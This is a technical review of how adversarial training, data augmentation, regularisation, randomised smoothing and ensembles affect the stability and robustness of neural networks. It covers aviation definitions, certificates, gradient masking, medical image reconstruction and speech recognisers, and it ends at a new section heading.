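# Adversarial training, data augmentation, regularisation and ensembles: how far they make neural networks stable

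## What stability means and how the methods try to improve it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Developers fit the weights to examples until the function turns inputs, such as photographs, into the outputs they want, such as the name of the object in the picture. The network is stable if small or ordinary disturbances of the input do not change the output much. A network that scores well on clear photographs can still fail on the same scenes in fog, and an attacker can often make it fail with pixel changes too small for a person to see.

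Researchers have tried four families of methods against this. In adversarial training, they alter each training example to increase the network's error as much as possible within a set limit, then train on the result. In data augmentation, they train on randomly altered copies of the examples. Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint that favours smoother or simpler functions. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks. Each method can raise a network's score on the disturbances its designers considered. It is much less clear whether the gain holds for other disturbances, or for rare, severe or combined ones, partly because the terminology is unclear.

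### Stability and robustness

Aviation regulators have had to write the difference down. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, published a concept paper in March 2024 with guidance for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic services. It defines the stability of a model by a condition on pairs of inputs:

$$\|x'-x\|<\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x')-f(x)\|<\varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ an input, $x'$ a disturbed version of it, and the double bars denote size. If the two inputs lie closer together than $\delta$, the two outputs must lie closer together than $\varepsilon$. Read as "for every $\varepsilon$ there is some $\delta$", this is only the textbook definition of continuity, which practically every network in use satisfies. It becomes a requirement once an engineer fixes both numbers. The condition also ignores whether the outputs are correct, so a network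 that returns the same output for every input is perfectly stable despite being useless.

Engineers at Airbus set numerical limits for stability in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024), which studies networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. Every load may vary by up to 5%, and every predicted stress must then stay within 5% of its original value, or within a fixed margin of 1 where the prediction is no larger than 10. Specialists in aircraft structures supplied these limits.

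In the concept paper, robustness is the wider term and means that a system keeps its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. For the machine-learning component, EASA splits this into "generalisation" and "robustness in adverse conditions", which include rare inputs, inputs from a different distribution than the training data, and attacks. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report that Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote for EASA under the project name MLEAP, compares this vocabulary with that of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. It finds no proper definition of algorithmic stability in the ISO/IEC documents, which ask for performance under "any circumstances" and so put regular and adverse inputs together under robustness. The report interprets EASA as using stability for regular inputs and robustness for adverse ones.

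Even these two documents differ slightly. The first half of robustness is "generalisation" in the concept paper but "model stability" in the MLEAP table. These are different properties, since a network can be right on most unseen inputs and still change its output sharply between neighbouring ones.

The agency's rules are also not yet final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposed AI regulations had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. In June, EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed third issue of the concept paper. Its announcement lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation as additions and mentions no change to either definition.

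Stability means that the output changes little when the input varies within ordinary operating conditions. Robustness means that performance holds when inputs are corrupted, unusual or chosen by an attacker. Separating the two is more useful for comparing training methods than using one word for both, because a method may well help with sensor noise and do nothing against an attacker.

### Perturbation sets and corner cases

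Both properties depend on which changes are considered. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines a model as robust if changes from a specified domain do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance. The tolerance depends on the use, and they would set a much stricter one for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

A perturbation is any change to an input that should not change the correct answer. A method's perturbation set is the collection of perturbations it is trained or tested on. Some sets are adversarial, such as all changes up to a given size per pixel. Others imitate natural changes, such as snow covering part of a traffic sign. Distribution shift is the more general problem of the training data differing from the data the model receives in use.

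Corner cases fit this scheme badly. EASA defines them relative to the operating conditions the component was designed for. An edge case has a rare value for one parameter of those conditions, a corner case has rare values for at least two at once, and an outlier lies outside the range of at least one parameter. Research on automated driving, which the MLEAP report reviews, uses the term more loosely. There, a corner case can also be a scene nobody considered in which several conditions coincide, each normal by itself. One picture shows people on cross-country skis crossing an icy, reflective road under a low winter sun. Corner cases in this looser sense are harder to test for, because searching for rare values of single parameters will not find them.

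Many corner cases are not perturbations. The scheme that EASA's contractors borrow from the driving literature runs from dead pixels and dirt on the windscreen, through weather and unknown objects, to familiar objects in odd places and events that unfold over several frames. Pixel errors and fog don't change the correct output, but a fence across the road does, so a network that ignored the fence would be stable but wrong. According to the report, a corner case can cease to be one once developers have put enough examples of it into the training and validation data. A good score on that case is then poor evidence of how the network will handle a new one.

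### Average and worst case

A simple classifier shows how far apart random and chosen disturbances can be. Suppose it takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Three colour values per pixel make 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies every input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ of plus or minus 1, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A disturbance that adds $\delta_i$ to each input changes the score by

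$$\sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i\,\delta_i .$$

An attacker who can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by pushing every input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction its weight makes harmful. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the score moves by $3{,}072\,\varepsilon$. With independent random noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon$, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Their variances add up to $3{,}072\,\varepsilon^2$, so the score typically moves by the square root of that, about $55\,\varepsilon$.

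With $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, a common limit in experiments on small images, the attacker can move the score by 96, while the noise typically moves it by about 1.7. The noise is very unlikely to overturn a score of 10, because that would take a swing of nearly six standard deviations, which happens less than once in a hundred million draws. The attacker can do it by changing each input by only 10/3,072, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The gap widens with the size of the image, since the ratio between the two effects is the square root of the number of inputs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio is about 388.

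Deep networks are not linear, but over short distances a linear approximation often describes them well enough for the same arithmetic to matter. That arithmetic also explains a difficulty at Airbus. The company used to check stability by sampling nearby inputs at random, which Ducoffe and colleagues call partial and computationally expensive. With 216 loads, random samples almost never land near the worst combination. Ducoffe and colleagues therefore start with an attack, and one success on any of the 81 outputs proves the network unstable at that point. If the attack fails, a fast method computes bounds on the outputs, and if those bounds don't prove stability, a slower exact solver checks the point. In their networks a simple attack found every unstable test point, though they acknowledge that more stable models may need stronger attacks.

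A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget alters the network's prediction on a given input. It holds even for changes that nobody thought to test, but it doesn't cover changes outside the budget.

### Norms and budgets

The budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that an attack may make. (In the aviation formula above, the same letter stands for the tolerance on the output.) The size of a change spread over many inputs depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. Three norms are common, and the linear classifier responds to them very differently.

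| Norm | How it measures a change | Largest move of the score at budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | The largest change to any single input | 3,072ε |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | about 55ε |
| L1 | The sum of the absolute changes | ε |

The resulting perturbation sets overlap, but neither contains the other. Changing each of the 3,072 inputs by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 1.7, which exceeds an L2 limit of 0.5. That L2 limit would let an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit. A network that withstands one set may therefore never have been exposed to the perturbations found only in the other.

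Norms are also only a rough proxy for what matters, which is whether the correct answer stays the same. Rotating a photograph of a cat by a few degrees doesn't change the correct label, but it changes many pixels by a lot, so the change is large under all three norms.

### The four training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$, which grows as the network's output $f_\theta(x)$ gets further from the correct answer $y$. The methods differ in how they change this average.

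Adversarial training puts a maximum inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each example, the inner part looks for the change $\delta$ in the perturbation set $S$ that raises the loss most, and the outer part fits the weights to the changed examples. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent approximates the solution by taking small steps that raise the loss. For the linear classifier, the exact solution is known, and it lowers the score in favour of the correct answer by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Training therefore tends to shrink any weight that adds more to this drop than it adds to accuracy.

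In data augmentation an average takes the place of the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Data augmentation draws the alteration $t$ at random from a set $T$ of, say, crops, colour changes or added noise, without regard to the network's weak points. A very harmful alteration that is drawn only once in a million times hardly affects the average loss. In the linear example, training with noise mostly produces output changes of about $55\,\varepsilon$ and almost never the worst-case change of $3{,}072\,\varepsilon$. However, augmentation takes little compute, and it can use changes such as blur or fog that no norm describes well.

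Regularisation leaves the examples alone and adds a term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\Big] + \lambda R(\theta)$$

The penalty $R$ may be the sum of the squared weights, or a measure of how fast the output changes as the input moves, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. Training with a little random noise is close to using the second kind of penalty. The formula contains no perturbation set, so the method is not tied to one kind of disturbance. However, a penalty on the slope at the training points puts no firm limit on how the function behaves some distance away from them.

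An ensemble changes the prediction and can leave the training of each member as it was:

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)$$

The $K$ networks may also vote. Combining them helps only to the extent that they make mistakes on different inputs, which developers usually encourage by giving them different starting weights, data or designs.

### How to measure a gain

Clean accuracy is accuracy on undisturbed test inputs. To measure stability under natural disturbances, researchers compare it with results on a corruption benchmark, a test set altered with noise, blur, fog, compression and similar effects, usually at five levels of severity. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe several ways to turn the results into a score, and the choice of score can change which of two networks ranks higher. The simplest score is accuracy under the disturbance divided by clean accuracy. A network that falls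 from 95% to 76% scores 0.80 and one that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85, although the first is more accurate both with and without the disturbance.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who built the benchmark ImageNet-C, instead divide a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Their relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Suppose a new network errs on 5% of clean images and 25% of foggy ones, while the reference network errs on 20% and 50%. The plain ratio is 0.50 and the relative one is 0.67, so some of the apparent gain in fog came from better recognition in general. Rohan Taori and colleagues test whether a network's accuracy on shifted data is higher than its clean accuracy would predict, based on the results of many other models.

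Worst-case tests have a different weakness, which is that they can overstate stability. Robust accuracy is accuracy after a stated attack within a stated budget. When the attack finds no harmful change, one may still exist that a stronger attack would find. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true accuracy within that budget.

Gradient masking is the best-known reason that bound can mislead. Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change of the input raises the loss fastest. Suppose the linear classifier returns only the sign of its score, plus 1 or minus 1. The output is now flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it stays where it started. Robust accuracy then appears to equal clean accuracy. But the change of 0.003 per input still changes the classification from cat to dog, and an attacker can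 compute it on a copy of the classifier without the last step. Real defences mask gradients in less obvious ways, sometimes without their designers' knowledge. Two warning signs are that an attack without gradients succeeds where a gradient attack fails, and that accuracy stays high however large the budget grows.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 in response to weak and badly tuned evaluations. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. This catches many cases of masking and makes figures from different laboratories comparable. But the attacks are the same for every defence, and a defence may happen to block those four and no others. A serious evaluation therefore adds an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Against the classifier that returns only a sign,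 the evaluator removes the sign. Against a defence that randomises its inputs, the evaluator may average the gradient over many random draws. There is no general recipe for adaptive attacks, so the strength of a failed one as evidence of robustness depends on the effort put into it.

Even an ingenious attacker in such a test has to stay inside the perturbation set that the evaluator chose, which is usually also the set the defence trained on. Real inputs are not restricted in this way. A gain carries over if it also appears on perturbations absent from training. ("Transfer" is reserved for attacks, which transfer when they fool a second network.) So for every method and every reported improvement, the question is how well a network trained on one perturbation set performs on another.

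## Training with noise and penalties on sensitivity

### From noise to a penalty on the slope

The simplest form of data augmentation adds random noise to every training example. Engineers knew by the early 1990s that this often improves a network's results on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that small noise works almost exactly like a penalty on the slope of the network's output. (Tikhonov regularisers are penalties on squared derivatives.)

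Take a network with a single output $f(x)$, a target $y$ and the squared error. Add to the input a noise vector $\xi$ whose components are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi^{\top}\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\xi^{\top}H\,\xi .$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists the slope of the output with respect to each input, and the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives. Now subtract $y$, square, and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\xi_i$ average to zero, as do products of two different components, while each $\xi_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. To order $\sigma^2$, the result is

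$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2\big]\approx (f-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2+\sigma^2 (f-y)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

(Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of one half on the last term, which is harmless because that term drops out.)

The first term is the ordinary error and the second penalises the squared slope. The last term is awkward, because it can be negative, and an algorithm that minimised the formula directly might push it down without limit. Earlier work had stopped there. Bishop's step was to look at the minimum. With squared error, the best output at any input is the average of the targets found there, and small noise shifts this optimum only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Averaged over the targets, $f-y$ is then of order $\sigma^2$ and the whole last term of order $\sigma^4$. Individual targets may still lie far from $f(x)$. What remains is

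$$(f-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2 ,$$

which is the regularised objective with $\lambda=\sigma^2$ and the mean squared slope as the penalty.

The result is exact for a linear function. The cat-and-dog classifier with 3,072 weights of plus or minus 1 has a squared slope of 3,072 everywhere, so the penalty is $3{,}072\,\sigma^2$, which equals the variance that noise adds to its score.

The formula also shows how much protection to expect against an attacker. A change of L2 size $\varepsilon$ can move the output by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f\|$. Training with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ therefore penalises the damage an attacker could do with an L2 budget of only $\sigma$, although the noise vector is typically $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 55, times as long. The penalty limits an L-infinity attacker even less tightly, because the damage then depends on the sum of the absolute slopes,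 which can be anywhere from 1 to 55 times $\|\nabla f\|$.

### Where the approximation fails

Bishop's argument requires small noise, plenty of data, and a network flexible enough to match the average target at every input. If the network underfits, its output still differs from that average, so the term containing the network's second derivatives does not vanish.

How small the noise must be for the expansion to hold depends on how quickly the function bends. Even noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a 32 by 32 colour image has a length of about 5.5, more than three times that of the largest change allowed at 8/255 per value. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and set negative ones to zero. These networks consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, so they have no useful second derivative. For these networks, the expansion holds only while the noise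 rarely moves an input across a kink.

For larger noise, an older result is a better guide. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) showed that a network trained with noisy inputs in effect learns the target function convolved with the noise density. Each output becomes an average of nearby targets, weighted by how likely the noise is to shift an input that far. This averaging smooths out accidental fluctuations, but if the noise is wide enough it also removes real boundaries between classes. Each example must also be presented many more times so that training can average over the noise.

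Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability given to the right class falls. Bishop repeated the derivation for this loss and found a penalty equal to the squared slope of the output probability $q$ divided by $q(1-q)$. In terms of the score $a$ that the network converts into $q$, the penalty is $q(1-q)\|\nabla a\|^2$. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when $q$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.99. A very confident network can therefore keep a steep score with almost no penalty, which is one reason to penalise the slope of the score directly.

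### Direct penalties

Bishop's *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) compared noise with explicit penalties, early stopping and the choice of architecture, and recommended explicit penalties for most practical purposes. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had already tried such a penalty in the early 1990s. Their "double backpropagation" computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, adds its squared length to the loss, and differentiates again to update the weights. The second differentiation adds computation to every training step. When a network has many outputs, their slopes with respect to the input form a matrix, the Jacobian, and later methods estimate its size from a few random directions instead of computing all of it.

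In 2019, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised changes in the gradient as well, to keep the function from turning steep just beyond the training points. They tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under a 20-step attack at 8/255, its accuracy was about 41%, compared with zero after ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell from about 96% to 83%. Adversarial training did somewhat better, with roughly 46% accuracy under attack and 87% on clean images.

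Gradient penalties have since come closer to matching adversarial training. Adrián Rodríguez-Muñoz, Tongzhou Wang and Antonio Torralba reported in 2024 that a plain gradient penalty reached 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet, against 56% for adversarial training, with about 60% of the compute. The penalty worked well only with smooth activation functions. This is consistent with the problem kinks cause for gradient penalties, since a ReLU network can have a gentle slope at a training point and a steep one just past the next kink.

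### Lipschitz constraints

A stricter approach bounds the slope everywhere. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the smallest number for which

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A bound on it gives a certificate at no extra cost. If every class score has a constant of at most $L$, a change of size $r$ can close the gap between the top two scores by at most $2Lr$, so the prediction is safe up to a radius of the gap divided by $2L$. Dividing all the scores by ten lowers $L$ and leaves this radius as it was, which means that only a large gap relative to $L$ is worth anything.

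Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable. Multiplying the largest stretch factors of its layers gives an upper bound, but usually a loose one. If ten layers each stretch changes in their input by at most a factor of 2, the bound is 1,024, even if no change is doubled by all ten. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) therefore describes certificates from global Lipschitz bounds as very loose for expressive networks.

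Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017, limit the product of the layers' stretch factors during training. After each training step, the algorithm replaces a weight matrix $W$ by $(1+\beta)W-\beta WW^{\top}W$, with a small $\beta$. This pulls every stretch factor of the matrix towards 1. On CIFAR-10, the constrained networks had about the same clean accuracy as ordinary ones and were more accurate under an attack that takes a single gradient step. Such an attack is a weak test by current standards, so the result is better evidence that the constraint preserves clean accuracy than that it makes networks robust.

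Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse showed in 2019 that ReLU networks with tight constraints cannot represent some very simple functions, including the absolute value. Each ReLU discards part of the signal, and a constrained layer cannot amplify the rest to compensate. They replaced ReLU with an activation that sorts its inputs, which loses nothing. Cohen and colleagues found a similar limitation in a different certified method, by Eric Wong and colleagues, whose own paper reports that many weights in its networks shrink to exactly zero.

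### Model size and the law of robustness

There may also be a limit that no penalty can remove. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. Let there be $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each and a model with $p$ parameters. The labels contain noise of variance $\tau^2$, and the model's mean squared error on the training data is below $\tau^2$ by a margin $\gamma$. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

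$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\gamma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order $\sqrt d$. Fitting the data with a constant that doesn't grow with $d$ takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof starts with a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$, which in high dimension $d$ takes nearly the same value on almost all random inputs. The chance that it matches $n$ random labels of plus or minus 1 is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ bounded parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which gives the law that $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

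The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of them concentrate around their mean. This holds for inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, and the theorem also allows mixtures of a limited number of isoperimetric distributions. The weights must not be extremely large. The labels must be noisy, because otherwise a small, smooth function might fit them exactly. Training must also push the error below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that the conclusion may not apply if training stops early. The theorem does not guarantee that a large network will be smooth.

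Later work has tested how much of this is needed. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, at the price of a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ that no longer contains the dimension. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, models with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before. It also gives explicit constants for the original setting:

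$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\frac{\gamma}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}},$$

where $c$ describes the input distribution and $Q$ is the number of parameters times a logarithm, plus a small term. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $nd$ is about 154 million. With $c=1$ and the most favourable margin, $\gamma=1$, the bound exceeds 1 only if $Q$ is below about 590. No practical image classifier is that small. The theorem establishes how smoothness must scale with size, and at present it is no use for judging a given network.

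Bubeck and Sellke tried to connect the law to real networks, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they guess an effective dimension of 15 to 150, far below the 784 pixels, from which they predict that a network needs one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most one billion. The comparison is imperfect because the theorem concerns the L2 norm and training error, while the experiments used the L-infinity norm and measured test accuracy.

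### Certificates from noise

Randomised smoothing gives up on bounding the network and uses noise at test time as well. Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the input. If $f$ chooses the top class with probability at least $p_A$, no change with an L2 size below

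$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. (A slightly more general formula uses the probability of the second class too.)

The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with the only known fact, that the top class has probability $p_A$ under noise. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Moving the input a distance $r$ towards the boundary lowers the top class's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r < R$. The proof does not depend on how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size.

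Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $f$ classifies 90% of the noisy copies correctly. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the certified radius is 0.64. An attacker could then change a single colour value by 163 of 255 brightness steps without changing the classification. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, however, the same radius covers only $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 3/255, per value. Covering the usual 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, and $f$ would have to classify all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies correctly.

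ImageNet certificates look weaker still when converted this way. The last column assumes images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same classifier | The radius as an equal change to every colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. The network must also be trained on images with the same noise, because ordinary training doesn't include such images. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and leaves a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the method can certify a radius of no more than about $4\sigma$. A prediction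 without a certificate, made from 100 copies, takes 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then gives no answer for 12% of images.

Cohen and colleagues argue that higher resolution need not weaken the guarantee, since a larger picture of the same scene remains recognisable under stronger noise. When an image goes from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of four, so $\sigma$ and the L2 radius can both grow fourfold. But the square root of the number of inputs, $\sqrt d$, also grows fourfold, so the guarantee per pixel doesn't change. Changing the type of noise doesn't solve this problem. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in 2020 that to certify a change of $\varepsilon$ in every value, the noise on a typical value must be of the order of $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$. For 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white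 is 1.

Researchers have recently tried to raise $p_A$ by smoothing several networks together. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train five networks with different noise levels or softened labels and certify their combined vote. On CIFAR-10, at a noise level of 0.25, their best variant raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 37% to 51%. At a noise level of 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 11% to 20%. The baseline is their own rerun of the single-network method, and the ensemble takes about five times as long to run.

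Sadig and colleagues' results under attack are much weaker evidence than the certificates. The method deliberately obscures its gradients, but the evaluation left out the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that works without gradients. They also aimed each attack at a single network rather than at the combined vote.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The formula for the certified radius has a second reading. Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues worked it out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image. If a flat boundary separates the errors from the rest, the nearest error lies at a distance of

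$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Smoothing guarantees that the new classifier $g$ makes no error within a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the image, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\mu$ is the error rate under noise. For the original network $f$, at least half of the noisy images have an error within that same distance, whatever the shape of the error region. This is because, among all error regions with the same probability under Gaussian noise, one with a flat boundary keeps the greatest distance from typical noisy images. With noise of 0.5 and 10% errors, the distance is again 0.64. Ford and colleagues measured distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and found them close to this flat-boundary estimate.

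A network that is 99% accurate under noise of 0.1 should thus have an error about 0.23 away, while the noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5. On this view, close adversarial examples follow from an ordinary error rate in a space with very many dimensions and don't require a special flaw in the network. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, a common L2 budget on CIFAR-10, the error rate would have to be below three in ten million. A test on 10,000 noisy images would usually fail to distinguish such a network from one with a hundred times the error rate, because even the worse network would most likely make no mistakes.

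So accuracy in noise and resistance to small attacks should improve together, but a large gain in accuracy brings only a small gain in resistance. Ford and colleagues therefore also proposed measuring accuracy in noise as a check on defences, which takes little computation. Some published defences had only hidden their gradients, and these did not improve accuracy in noise either.

### Image reconstruction

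In medical imaging, a network constructs an image from a limited number of scanner measurements, and instability appears as false detail. Vegard Antun and colleagues tested six such networks for magnetic resonance imaging and computed tomography in *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI* (2020). Tiny changes to the input, chosen to alter the output as much as possible, caused severe artefacts in several networks. Some networks also blurred or lost small details that were absent from their training data, such as letters and symbols inserted into the scans. Some produced worse images when they received more measurements. Older methods, which find a simple image consistent with the measurements, stayed stable.

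A small calculation shows where the trouble comes from and what noise can do about it. Suppose an image has a strong component, which the scanner records at full strength, and a weak one, which it records at a tenth. A network trained on noise-free measurements learns to multiply the weak signal by 10, and it multiplies any disturbance of that signal by 10 too. Now add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training measurements, and let both components vary with variance 1. The best multiplier for a component recorded at strength $a$ is

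$$h=\frac{a}{a^2+0.1^2},$$

which is 0.99 for the strong component and 5 for the weak one. The network is now half as sensitive to a disturbance, but it shows the weak component at half its true contrast. If that component is a small tumour, the stability has a price.

Martin Genzel, Jan Macdonald and Maximilian März replied to Antun and colleagues in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?*. They searched for worst-case changes to the measurements and compared the resulting errors with those of total-variation minimisation, a classical method with proven stability. Standard networks with no special defence were about as robust, including on real magnetic resonance data. The researchers attribute part of the earlier instability to training on noise-free simulated measurements, and they propose adding noise to those measurements. The two results are compatible,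 since the groups tested different networks with different training. Together they give little support for calling instability a general property of deep reconstruction, or for assuming that a given network is stable.

In 2023, Anselm Krainovic, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Reinhard Heckel proved that, for removing noise from a signal with a linear method, training with the right amount of added Gaussian noise gives the best possible estimator against the worst L2 perturbation. No result this strong is known for classifiers. In experiments with deep networks, added noise made denoising, deblurring and magnetic resonance imaging more robust, but for tasks beyond denoising it could fall short of training on worst-case changes. This may be because, as in the example above, an attacker would put the whole perturbation into the weak component, while the added noise is the same for both components.

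### Carry-over to other noise and to attacks

Training on one kind of random noise helps with most other kinds. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, trained three network designs on random perturbations drawn from balls or spheres of different norms, then tested each on nine norms. Apart from $L_0$ noise, which sets a small share of the values to black or white, training on noise from any norm protected against noise from all the others. Training on $L_{0.5}$ noise even protected better against $L_\infty$ noise than training on $L_\infty$ noise did.

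Protection that carries over between random noise in different norms is no evidence that protection carries over between attacks. In thousands of dimensions, random draws from an $L_2$ ball and an $L_\infty$ ball of suitable size both add a little noise to every value and have nearly the same total length. Siedel and colleagues found that draws from similar norms mostly land in the same region. An attacker, however, picks the rare directions in which the balls differ. $L_0$ noise looks different, and protection largely failed to carry over to or from the other kinds of noise.

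Outside pixel noise a single norm helped little. For one network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error rates were as follows.

| Training | Clean images | Random noise, nine norms | Blur, weather and other corruptions without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.2% | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| L2 noise, size up to 2.5 | 29.0% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| L-infinity noise, size up to 0.04 | 28.9% | 37.4% | 47.0% |
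| Mixture of L0, L2 and L-infinity noise | 26.0% | 28.4% | 41.8% |

The mixture did better in every column than either kind of strong noise alone, and it gained a few points on corruptions not used in training. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, the gain on those corruptions averaged less than one point.

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) tested whether training with noise protects speech recognisers against attack. They trained each of four recognisers in three ways: on clean speech, with changes of speed, and with changes of speed, background noise and echo. Then, with full access to each model, they altered recordings to make it transcribe a sentence they had chosen. Full augmentation cut the attack's success rate from 88.3% to 74.0% for one recogniser and from 98.3% to 96.0% for another.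 For the other two, the rate stayed at 100%.

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves adversarial robustness, which is true of the first recogniser in a limited sense. The attacker still succeeds three times out of four, but with a perturbation about 3 decibels louder than before. The same model also improved most in ordinary noise, where its word error rate fell from 19.5% to 11.5%, while the two that never resisted the attack barely improved. Ford and colleagues would predict this pattern. The result for the recogniser built on wav2vec, a large pretrained speech model, doesn't fit it. Training with changes of speed alone forced the attacker to use a perturbation nearly 6 decibels louder, and adding background noise and echo to the training removed that advantage entirely.

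## Image augmentation tested on corruptions it did not resemble

### Networks trained on one distortion

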